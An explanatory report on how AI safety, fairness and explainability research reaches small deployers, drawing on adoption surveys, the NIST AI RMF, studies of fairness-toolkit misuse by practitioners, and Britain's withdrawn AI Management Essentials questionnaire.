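# How AI safety research reaches organisations that deploy AI without their own experts

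## Organisations that use AI without specialists, and how research reaches them

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and of how people can test, limit and oversee them. It includes work on fairness (whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others), on security, and on the behaviour of large language models. Most of this research comes from universities, AI companies and government institutes. But most organisations that use AI are places like shops, accountants, letting agencies, clinics and councils, and they use systems that somebody else built. Such an organisation is a deployer, and the company that supplies its system is the vendor.

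A deployer can do harm with a system that its vendor built carefully. A recruiter can use a screening tool on applicants unlike anyone in its training data, and a shop can connect a chatbot to an outdated price list. Some hospitals run predictive models they have never tested on their own patients. Research is relevant to all of these mistakes, but a shop or a clinic rarely employs anyone who reads research papers. Standards bodies, government agencies, trade associations and professional networks therefore act as intermediaries, turning research into something a non-specialist can act on. Controlled evidence on how well this works is scarce.

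### Who the deployers are

Estimates of how many organisations deploy AI depend heavily on the question asked. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of whether firms had used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share that had stayed between 17% and 20%. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. The Bureau reworded its question in November 2025, from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI "in any business function", so the survey's earlier figures are not comparable.

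According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that uses the same Census survey, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. The figure is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions.

In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to the Eurostat data in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025). These figures exclude smaller firms.

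Britain's two official surveys give different estimates of how many businesses use AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), puts the share at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. For businesses with fewer than ten employees, it gives 28%. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, for which Ipsos questioned 4,450 businesses on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the share at 51% for firms of 10 to 49 people and higher for larger firms. The ONS shows respondents a list of technologies, whereas the Ipsos definition mentions ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini by name and includes free tools. The Ipsos survey also covers only businesses that handle digital data. The ONS notes that the British figure reaches 71% when the respondents are senior executives.

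Workers report more AI use than their employers do. In the ONS comparison, 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Some of the gap comes from people using AI to study and some from measurement error, but part of it is probably staff using chatbots that their firm has never approved or noticed, which means the firm is deploying AI without knowing it. The ONS business survey also excludes finance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education, so its totals leave out councils and NHS clinics.

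The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* gives the best view of how use and formal rules vary with size:

| | Sole traders | Up to 9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for any purpose* | 40% | 41% | 51% | 58% | 82% |
| Use a customer service chatbot* | 4% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 21% |
| Have a formal written AI policy** | 3% | 8% | 17% | 22% | 56% |

*\* of businesses that handle digital data. \*\* of businesses that use AI.*

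Across all sizes, 5% of AI-using businesses had a written policy and another 12% had informal guidance. (The survey's executive summary gives the combined 17% as the share with no policy; the detailed chapter makes clear that it is the share with one.)

Few of these firms are hiring people with AI expertise either. In the ONS data, about 2% of the smallest businesses and 10% of the largest had recruited people with AI-related skills. Recruitment is a generous measure of expertise, because someone hired to write prompts may not know how to test a model. Businesses most often got AI through free software or software bought from outside suppliers. Only 11% of businesses with ten or more employees had given AI training to more than half of their staff.

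Vendors and trade groups publish much more favourable numbers. Mitchell (2026), in *SMBs take cautious approach to AI adoption, study finds*, reports a survey of 520 small and midsize businesses by GTIA, a trade association for the IT industry, in which 44% said they had an acceptable-use policy for AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the British survey's because the countries and definitions differ. It is also weak evidence for any percentage, because the article does not explain how GTIA chose its respondents, and GTIA's analyst concludes from the results that IT service providers can help clients with governance, a service those providers sell. Half of the respondents already worked with an outside IT provider on AI, which is a hint that for many small firms that provider may be the only intermediary they ever meet.

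### What arrives inside the product and what arrives as guidance

Alignment research, the study of how to make a model do what its developers and users intend, reaches a small firm mostly without any effort by its staff. The developers of frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) train them on people's ratings of their answers, teach them to refuse certain requests and test them before release. A firm that rents the model gets the results of that work without having to understand it. However, its staff cannot easily check those results, and the vendor can change them with the next update.

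Somebody at the deployer has to act on findings about fairness, security, testing and human oversight, because these findings concern how a system behaves in a particular setting. For example, a vendor cannot know in advance whether a chatbot will describe a letting agency's deposit rules correctly. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a developer's early choices shape what a system can do, the setting shapes its effects, and the people in charge of one part often cannot see or control the others. These findings therefore come as guidance, in the form of frameworks, guides, templates, checklists and courses.

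The border between the two is unclear, and officials are still defining it. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users in its list of remaining work. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and visibility into deployed systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A small firm may currently have neither when its chatbot goes wrong.

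### From paper to framework: the NIST AI RMF

Research usually reaches organisations without AI specialists in several steps, and some of its content is lost at each one. Researchers publish a paper, and a standards body or agency adds the finding to a framework or standard. Someone then turns that into a guide or a tool. A member of staff reads the guide or uses the tool, and somebody makes a decision.

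Machine learning researchers have shown many times that a model that does well on data resembling its training data can do much worse on other data. An organisation that uses AI without specialists might be a ten-person firm that sells bicycle parts online and rents a chatbot to answer customers on its website.

In American guidance, the finding fits most naturally in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of all sizes in all sectors, after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. Its core has four functions. In the table below, the first three rows use NIST's own text, and the fourth follows a paraphrase in *Core Functions*, by the audit firm I.S. Partners.

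| Function | What a deployer does under it | At the bicycle-parts firm |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, names responsible people, trains staff, keeps an inventory of AI systems, plans for the failure of high-risk third-party systems | The owner records that the firm uses the chatbot, who looks after it and who answers customers if it breaks |
| Map | Writes down the purpose, users, limits, likely harms and third-party components, then makes a first go/no-go decision | She notes that it will answer questions on fit, delivery and refunds, and what a wrong answer on each would cost |
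| Measure | Tests the system before deployment and regularly in use, and documents the results | An employee puts customers' questions to it and counts the wrong answers |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them, including those from third-party tools, and prepares for incidents | The owner narrows what the chatbot may answer, or switches it off |

The research finding appears under "measure" in NIST's core text. Subcategory 2.3 is about performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and subcategory 2.5 adds that the limits of generalisation should be documented. The two subcategories summarise the science fairly but leave out what a person would need to apply it: how large the drop in accuracy tends to be, which changes in the data cause it, how many test cases are enough, and what error rate is too high. NIST could hardly have included these details, because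 they differ between a chatbot and a cancer detector and the framework has to cover both.

It is also long, with 37 subcategories in govern and map alone and 13 more in a single category of measure. NIST states that the subcategories are not a checklist and that users may select from them according to their resources. That freedom is useful to a bank with a risk department, but the bicycle-parts firm does not have the expertise to work out which subcategories matter.

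NIST is now revising the framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above the current text. Read literally, the order covers the category on workforce diversity under govern and perhaps the subcategory on environmental impact under measure. It does not mention fairness and bias, but an editor who read it broadly could change that subcategory too. NIST has also published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for critical infrastructure in April 2026, both listed on the overview page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. Among the agency's topics, the framework is now listed under *Super intelligence*, the heading of a page first published in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026.

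The main international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls the AI that it builds or uses. Unlike with the AI RMF, an outside auditor can certify that an organisation conforms to it. The certificate covers only the management system, but a buyer who sees it on a vendor's website could easily take it as a guarantee that the vendor's chatbot gives correct answers.

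### From framework to guide to a member of staff

NIST offers help with the next step in a companion Playbook, which suggests concrete actions for the subcategories. It also writes short introductions for small organisations, but none of the four listed in its *Small Business Quick-Start Guides* (2024, updated November 2025) covers the AI RMF. One has "Risk Management Framework" in its title, but it covers an older framework for information security and privacy.

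A guide writer with two pages to fill will shorten "conditions similar to deployment settings" to something like "test the system before you use it". An employee at the bicycle-parts firm reads this and types in ten polite, correctly spelled questions about products he knows well. The chatbot answers them all correctly. He has followed the advice, but the guide left out the research finding behind it, which was that easy and familiar cases are a poor guide to the rest. Some shortening is reasonable, since nobody at the firm would have read the paper, but the reason for a rule is often cut first, and a reader who does not know the reason cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

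In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 46% of businesses using AI knew of no regulatory guidance on it, and only 10% said they understood what the guidance involves. Among those aware of it, 19% agreed that it was clear and easy to understand and 22% disagreed. Of the firms that understood the guidance, 30% had a written policy, compared with 1% of those that had never heard of it. This gap may not be due to understanding, because large firms are more likely both to understand the guidance and to have a policy, and a firm that sets out to write a policy will look for guidance first.

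Organisations without AI specialists lack what management research calls absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Their central claim was that this ability depends mostly on what people in the firm already know. People learn new things more easily when they already know something related, so a company that does its own research also becomes better able to understand other people's. One well-informed person who reads the outside literature can help, but only if colleagues know enough to follow what that person tells them. Hired consultants are a partial substitute at best, because using complex knowledge also requires familiarity with the firm's own routines and needs.

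The theory implies that a firm with little prior knowledge is also bad at noticing that it lacks any, so it does not invest and falls further behind. The ONS data loosely fit this. Of the businesses that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, 62% were training or retraining staff, compared with about 26% of those that reported no barriers. Some businesses in the second group surely have all the skills they need, but others may not know what they are missing, and the survey cannot separate the two. Cohen and Levinthal tested their argument on the research spending of American manufacturers, so applying it to a firm with ten employees and no laboratory is reasoning by analogy.

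### From a member of staff to a decision

Even if the employee tests the chatbot properly and finds that it misquotes the refund terms, he may have no authority to change anything. The owner may have paid for a year in advance. Or the firm may have written its testing policy because a large customer wanted to see one, without intending to act on the results.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this last situation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the world around them regards those structures as proper and modern. A department or a written procedure brings legitimacy, and with it customers, funding and protection from blame, even if it doesn't improve the work, and often it gets in the way. Organisations cope by decoupling: they keep the formal structure for outsiders to see, carry on working as before,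 and avoid checking too closely whether the two match. This need not be dishonest, since people assume in good faith that their colleagues are following the procedure. The paper is theoretical, with illustrations but no dataset of its own, so it offers an explanation of why a policy might have little effect on daily work, but no estimate of how often that happens.

Low absorptive capacity and decoupling look much the same from outside, because in both cases the organisation has a policy on file and a chatbot that nobody has tested. They need different remedies. Staff who cannot carry out a test need a better tool, training or an expert on loan. If the policy exists for show, a clearer guide will mostly produce a better-written policy, and change has to come from someone who looks at the results, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator. An organisation can also have both problems, which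 makes the diagnosis harder.

### Four levels of uptake

"Using the guidance" can therefore mean four different levels of use, and the bicycle-parts firm could be at any of them.

1. **The document exists.** The owner downloads a template, adds the firm's name and saves a policy that promises a chatbot test every quarter.
2. **The step is carried out.** Each quarter an employee types in his ten polite questions and ticks a box.
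3. **It is carried out correctly.** He takes fifty real questions from last month's emails, with the misspellings and the angry ones left in, checks every answer against the firm's actual terms, and repeats the exercise whenever the vendor updates the model.
4. **Its result changes a decision.** Nine of the fifty answers are wrong, all of them about refunds, and the owner has the chatbot pass refund questions to a person.

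Uptake that stops at the first or second level is superficial adoption. The second level can leave a firm worse off than no test at all, if the owner gives the chatbot more to do because the box has been ticked. Surveys mostly measure the first level, because a question about a policy is easy to ask and answer. The British figure of 17% with a policy or guidance does not measure whether anybody tests anything.

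A small firm can also skip the first level. The owner of a ten-person company may test the chatbot carefully without writing anything about it. Her firm would count as a failure in a survey of policies, even though it does better than many firms that pass.

The fourth level is the hardest to observe. If the chatbot answers all fifty questions correctly, the owner keeps it running, as she would have done without the test. An unchanged decision can therefore mean either that the result was good or that she ignored it. The informative cases are those where a test went badly and somebody had to decide what to do about it.

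## Fairness and explanation toolkits used without the underlying training

Some research on fairness and on explaining models reaches users as free software. Researchers publish code with their papers, so others can run the methods without working through the mathematics. A toolkit is a collection of such code. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. SHAP shows how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction.

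To use a fairness toolkit, a person supplies a table listing each individual's group, the model's decision and, for many fairness metrics, the correct answer. The software compares the groups on one or more metrics and offers methods for narrowing any gaps between them. Some methods change the data before training, some change the training itself, and others change the decisions afterwards, for instance by setting a different pass mark for each group.

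SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Suppose a model predicts how likely job applicants are to stay for a year, using only their experience and their commute. Its average prediction is 40%, but for one applicant it predicts 60%, and SHAP divides the extra 20 points between the two inputs. Given only her experience, the model would predict 55%, and given only her commute, 50%. If experience comes first, it gets 15 points and the commute gets 5. If the commute comes first, each gets 10. SHAP averages over the two orders, so experience gets 12.5 points and the commute 7.5. These scores describe the model, and are not evidence that experienced people stay longer or that the model's data are sound.

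Researchers had reason to expect toolkits to spread good practice. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies and public institutions built them to make fairness methods easier to adopt. Before that, anyone testing a model for bias had to program the test from scratch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in industry praise the toolkits for removing that work. Toolkits also seem to reduce the need for absorptive capacity, because whoever wrote the code has already understood the paper, but the user still has to choose a measure and interpret the result.

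### Two measures that disagree

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that a system selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. Auditors report this ratio under New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools. The true-positive rate is the share of a group's qualified applicants that the system selects. A system satisfies equal opportunity if its true-positive rate is the same for every group.

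Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and 50 people in A and 25 in B are qualified. The first system in the table selects all the qualified applicants in both groups and no one else, so equal opportunity holds. But its selection rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, so the impact ratio for B is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5.

| | Selects exactly the qualified | Selects 25 qualified people from each group | Selects 50 people from each group, including all the qualified |
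|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 25% | 25% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| True-positive rate, A and B | 100% and 100% | 50% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Unqualified people selected, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 25 |

The other two systems raise the impact ratio to 1. The second passes over 25 qualified people in group A, which violates equal opportunity. The third satisfies both measures but selects 25 unqualified people in group B. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, a system can select from both at the same rate only by making mistakes.

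A user who does not know which measure fits can truthfully report either "We find 100% of qualified applicants in both groups" or "group B's selection rate is half of group A's" for the first system. The two statements leave very different impressions.

The choice depends largely on how people were labelled "qualified". In real data, the label usually comes from past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. If the managers underrated people in group B, then some of the 75 "unqualified" people in it could do the job. The true-positive rate will not reveal this because it counts only people the managers rated as qualified. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a biased system from a real difference between the applicants. To choose sensibly, a recruiter has to know something about the job and how the firm collected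 its records, which the software cannot supply.

### Picking a measure and dropping a column

Balayn and colleagues studied how toolkits change people's work. They recruited 30 people with 2 to 15 years of experience who were responsible for developing, deploying or evaluating machine learning models. Participants who were new to the toolkits described how they would build a model, took a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360 and then did a second task. The researchers compared these participants' answers before and after the tutorial, and with those of people who already used a toolkit.

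The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They had no effect on whether participants considered harms that the metrics leave out, such as those of a system that nobody should have built. Balayn and colleagues also found that a toolkit could encourage a "checkbox culture", in which people run the tests without thinking about their limits. In the later review, Deng, Balayn and colleagues report that many participants ran every available metric without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. In the applicant example above, this would mean computing both measures and showing the customer only the 100%.

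These participants were probably more conscientious than most. They took part without pay, typically to learn about the harms of AI, and the researchers recruited some of them through the toolkits' chat channels. It is therefore hard to attribute the misuse to indifference.

Another common but understandable mistake is trying to stop a model from discriminating by sex by deleting the column that records it. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 practitioners who thought aloud as they worked, and surveyed 56. Of the nine who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute, seven tried to deal with bias by removing or ignoring it.

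Deleting the gender column from a dataset often fails to remove bias, because other columns carry much of the same information. In a recruiter's records, these may include career breaks, part-time work and the name of a school. If past managers favoured men, a model trained on their decisions can reproduce much of that preference from the remaining columns. Deleting the gender column also makes the bias harder to find, since the toolkit can't compare groups without data on who belongs to each.

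The intuition has some basis, though. Many countries forbid employers to treat applicants differently because of their sex, and Balayn and colleagues point out that one standard fix, a separate pass mark for each group, amounts to direct discrimination. A trained user would normally leave sex out of the model's inputs but keep the column for testing.

Some participants in the 2022 interviews also copied the toolkit's example code into their own work. Most programmers learn a new tool this way, but the measure in an example was chosen for a different problem and may not suit theirs. Nine people are too few to estimate how common any of these mistakes is, but they show that people who build models professionally can make them even while using the toolkit.

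### Trust in explanation charts

The evidence on explanation tools is older but includes a randomised comparison. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use charts to find faults in a model. They interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met at work, then built six such problems into an exercise based on incomes from 1994 US census data. For example, they replaced the ages of one in ten people earning over $50,000 with 38, the average age, as an analyst might when filling in missing values. A model trained on the altered data therefore predicted high incomes for people aged exactly 38.

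Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model with a printed tutorial and one of two tools, chosen at random. Five used SHAP and six used InterpretML, which in this study produced a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve for each input, so a user can look at each curve directly.

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Four people noticed something odd about age, and only one noticed that the data contained three different names for a federal employee. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

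The researchers then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two thirds gave the model a favourable rating.

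Every chart had an axis showing a score, but only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the score meant. About half had no correct idea, and many of these thought it was the model's prediction. Participants who had more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. This correlation comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, but it is what one would expect if training matters.

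The participants had nothing to lose if the model went into use, and people might look harder at one that decides their own customers' loans. Another small study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), is more encouraging. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used a different explanation tool to answer questions, although they struggled with background concepts. This suggests that a person can get some use out of a tool without understanding all of the theory. Kaur and colleagues set a harder task, which was to notice that the data were wrong when no question mentioned it.

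### More use since 2023, and the same gaps

These studies date from 2020 to 2023, and practice has changed since. Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work with AI in industry. In studies from before 2022, participants often knew little about the toolkits or first encountered them during the research. In studies since 2023, many participants were already using them, and some adapted them to their own products.

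More than 120 of the 161 studies report that people lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, even when it is part of their job. In more than 120 of the studies, employers gave the work lower priority than building and releasing products. With counts this high, many companies in the literature must have both problems.

Startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting support for such work. The review cites a 2021 study by Keeley Crockett and colleagues, in which people at small businesses and startups accepted that they should check their models for bias but had little time for it while they were trying to keep the business going.

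The review counts papers rather than people, and most of its evidence is self-reported. It found 106 interview studies and only two controlled experiments. The rise in adoption may also partly reflect a change in who takes part in the studies. Companies have created specialist jobs in this field, and at least one of the recent studies that report regular fairness testing interviewed such specialists, who would naturally know the toolkits. However, the authors have little reason to exaggerate the misuse, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and Microsoft produced Fairlearn.

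Most of the studies also concern models that classify or score people, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. The impact ratio is calculated from decisions, such as selected or rejected, and a chatbot that answers questions about bicycle parts does not select anyone. Its owner would first have to define unequal treatment, perhaps as more wrong answers for customers who write in imperfect English, and then collect examples. According to Deng, Balayn and colleagues, even people in the industry struggle to define a fair output for such systems, and the standard fairness libraries offer little help in judging a conversation.

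### From people who build AI to people who buy it

Nearly everyone in these studies works for an organisation that develops AI, so extending the results to a letting agency or a clinic is an inference. People with less training would plausibly make the same mistakes at least as often, and the link between experience and caution in Kaur's survey gives this some support. But deployers are in a different position from developers, and some of the mistakes may never arise for them.

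A clinic that buys a risk score will seldom run the explanation tool SHAP on it. SHAP has to work with the model itself or query it many times with altered inputs, and a vendor may show its customers only the final score. Fairness measures need less access. A recruiter who knows each applicant's group and the tool's decision can calculate selection rates in a spreadsheet. The true-positive rate is harder to calculate, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

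The toolkits were not designed for people without the underlying training. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of 27 toolkits for AI ethics, found that most of them present the work as a technical job for individual technical staff. They also urge those staff to involve a wider range of people, but give little support for doing so.

A small deployer is more likely to see these measures in a vendor's sales material. The vendor of the first hiring system above could truthfully advertise equal true-positive rates and leave out the impact ratio. The buyer can respond without running any software, but she needs to know that another measure exists and to ask who decided which applicants were qualified. With the number of applicants and selections in each group, she could calculate the impact ratio in a minute.

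### Remedies that few people have tested

The most common proposal is to build the missing training into the tool. The software would explain what each metric measures and when it is unsuitable, and would warn users about to misapply it. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues proposed such warnings and learning materials in 2022 but did not test them. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* likewise argues that a tutorial should be an integral part of an explanation tool.

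Kaur's participants had a tutorial that explained the scores, but most still could not say what the scores meant, so a printed page may not help either. A warning that appears when the user makes the mistake might work better, but that is a guess until somebody compares the two.

Other researchers want tools to fit the way people already work, so that a fairness test takes little extra time. This should help people carry out the step, which is the second level of uptake, but it may not help them carry it out correctly, which is the third. Kaur and colleagues argue that explanation tools should make people slow down, because attractive charts encourage quick judgements, whereas much of the literature in the 2026 review asks for tools that need less time and expertise. A tool could perhaps do both by automating the arithmetic and making the user stop to consider which measure to use.

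The review found 19 studies that made proposals for a particular kind of AI, industry or stage of work. Many used co-design, in which researchers build a tool with the people who will use it. In one, ten practitioners helped design Farsight, which prompts developers to think about possible harms while they build an application on a language model. In another, developers and compliance specialists helped write and evaluate a template for assessing an AI system's impact, and users praised it as practical. Such praise is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't show whether users would find more problems with the template than without it. The review notes that researchers often evaluate their tools away from the deadlines and budgets of real projects. It describes no controlled trial comparing the same toolkit with and without built-in guidance.

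The nearest thing to such a trial is the comparison between the two explanation tools in Kaur's survey. People who saw the GAM charts answered more questions about them correctly than people who saw the SHAP charts, and found the task less demanding. However, the two groups rated the model about equally ready for deployment. InterpretML is a Microsoft product, and five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, so an independent repeat would be useful.

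## Government guides for small firms in Britain and Australia

Governments have tried to condense the research on AI risk into a few pages of instructions for people such as the owner of a shop or a letting agency, who may lack the data and coding skills that fairness toolkits require. Britain drafted such a guide in 2024 and abandoned it in 2026. Australia published one in 2025 as a follow-up to an earlier standard.

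### The questions in AI Management Essentials

In November 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released a draft questionnaire called AI Management Essentials, or AIME. Many businesses found the existing standards hard to navigate, according to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024). Officials therefore chose three prominent frameworks and turned their common themes into multiple-choice questions. The Institute of Directors' *Business explainer the AI Management Essentials tool* names the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as sources. DSIT tried a prototype in three pilots with companies, then discussed it at three workshops, one of them with small firms.

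The draft had ten sections and about fifty questions on how a firm manages AI, not on whether any particular product works. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)* (2026) preserves the wording. Three of the questions show what a firm needed to know to answer them.

| Draft question, shortened | What the person answering has to know |
|---|---|
| Do you have clear definitions of fairness for AI systems that directly affect individuals? | Which measures of fairness exist, and which one suits the decision |
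| Do you design your risk assessments to produce consistent, valid and comparable results? | How to score risks on a common scale, and how to tell whether the scores are any good |
| Do you have records of all the training data behind the AI systems you buy? | What data the vendor used |

The fairness question applies even to the bicycle-parts firm, because DSIT counted chatbots as systems that directly affect individuals. Its glossary describes fairness as a broad principle found in many areas of law but gives no way to measure it. A recruiter whose tool selects group B at half the rate of group A could honestly answer "yes, for all" if it had defined fairness as equal true-positive rates.

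A risk assessment is consistent if two employees would rate the same chatbot alike, and valid if the ratings match what goes wrong. It is comparable if it rates the chatbot on the same scale as the firm's other software, such as its stock-ordering system. Banks employ people to design such scales, but the owner of a ten-person firm is more likely to tick "yes" to these criteria because she tried to be careful.

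A firm that rents a language model can rarely answer "yes" to the question about training data in DSIT's draft. If it chose "not for any", it was told to skip the next question, about checking that data for harmful bias. That question came with a suggestion to ask the vendor for the results of bias audits, so a firm that answered honestly would have missed the only advice in the section that it could easily have followed. Similarly, a firm with no definition of fairness skipped the questions about detecting unfair outcomes. DSIT planned to generate a list of recommended actions from each firm's answers, which might have fixed this, but the draft did not include those recommendations.

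DSIT intended AIME mainly for small firms and start-ups. It suggested a chief technology officer or a software engineer for the more technical questions and said an AI ethics officer might also help, but most firms with ten employees have none of these staff.

### Sixty-five responses and a withdrawal

DSIT's consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) lists the respondents as businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services. The government's reply, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), reports that "the vast majority" of respondents considered AIME valuable and found its structure sensible. The reply gives no counts for any question and does not separate the views of small firms from those of lawyers and trade bodies, so the approval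 is weak evidence that a shop owner could have completed the questionnaire.

Respondents objected to technical terms and to questions that called for a subjective judgement. They also pointed out that AIME did not adapt to a firm's size or to whether it built or bought AI. Firms that bought AI often could not see the vendor's training data or internal processes, so they could not answer questions about bias or where the data came from.

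Respondents asked for more material on monitoring, staff skills, ethics, legal duties and international frameworks, though some wanted a simpler tool. Some thought the data protection questions repeated existing law, while others wanted more of that law in the tool. Consultations on short documents often have this problem, because each respondent can see what is missing from their own field and few have a reason to propose cuts.

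The law firm Cripps discussed the draft with its own consultation group. Nearly everyone in the group wanted opening questions to establish what kind of organisation was answering. Most also disliked the yes-or-no format. AIME would record the same answer for a firm with a thorough AI policy and a firm with an incoherent one. A firm could also choose the answers that scored well. This would have mattered more if government buyers had required suppliers to complete the questionnaire, as DSIT was considering. Respondents to the official consultation said somebody would then have to audit the answers.

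A sizeable minority of the Cripps group defended the yes-or-no format. They thought reaching many firms new to AI was worth the risk of recording some wrong answers. One participant, who ran a small firm and had no time to read long guidance, was glad that the draft was "not wordy". The same person saw little point in AIME without a certificate to show to customers, and asked "then why would I bother with it?"

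In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME or require it of government suppliers. It accepted that AIME's scope had been too broad, and said future guidance would cover only basic governance measures for small firms that deploy AI.

DSIT could have fixed part of the problem fairly easily by first asking whether a firm builds or buys AI, then letting buyers skip many of the questions they could not answer. The draft's section on data management already let firms that trained no models of their own skip most of its questions. Plain language would have helped less than respondents seemed to hope, because an instruction such as "Define fairness" is already plain, but choosing a definition is hard.

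### What small British firms have been offered since

DSIT does not appear to have published the promised guide. The closest equivalent is *AI Governance for Business* (March 2026), a report connected with BridgeAI, a government-backed programme to help industries adopt AI. It contains an "AI Use Case Framework" for writing a structured profile of each way an organisation uses AI, and advice on identifying and reducing risks. Briefings on the framework's first version applied it to examples from farming, construction, the creative industries and transport. Starting from a particular use seems sensible for a firm with one chatbot, because the owner knows what the chatbot does even if she cannot describe the firm's "AI management system".

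In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned guidance on cyber security for smaller businesses adopting AI. In June the minister referred to a technical standard, EN 304 223, and its implementation guide, both from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (UK Parliament, 2026). The minister wrote that small firms "should consider this standard" while the government decided whether they needed anything more. Small firms had found AIME too technical, so many of them will probably not read EN 304 223.

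The Federation of Small Businesses then asked for a government-backed "Responsible AI Essentials" certificate. Its survey, reported in CLH News' *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*, found that 34% of small firms would be more likely to adopt technology with better guidance on implementing it. The federation also wants standardised model cards, short documents describing a model, to explain how the provider uses a customer's data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the cards also covered training data, they could answer some of the questions that buyers in the consultation could not resolve, because the vendor would write the information down once for all its customers.

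Recent government support has concentrated on getting firms to use more technology. In December 2026 the government announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance companies to offer small firms discounts, AI coaching and training, some of it in cyber security (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses save*). Several of these companies sell AI products, so they may not be the best source of advice on when not to use one.

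### Cyber Essentials, the model for AIME

DSIT had planned to turn AIME into an interactive tool loosely based on one for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic computer security. Cyber Essentials covers five technical controls, including keeping software up to date and limiting who can use an account. A firm fills in a self-assessment, which a certification body verifies. For a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Certificates last a year.

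Cyber Essentials has been evaluated far more than any AI guide. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never held one for DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), and interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. Of the surveyed users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% believed that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. However, organisations that had never taken part reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluators suspected overconfidence, partly because users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. A firm's own opinion of its security is therefore poor evidence of how secure it is, and the same probably applies to firms that say they use AI responsibly.

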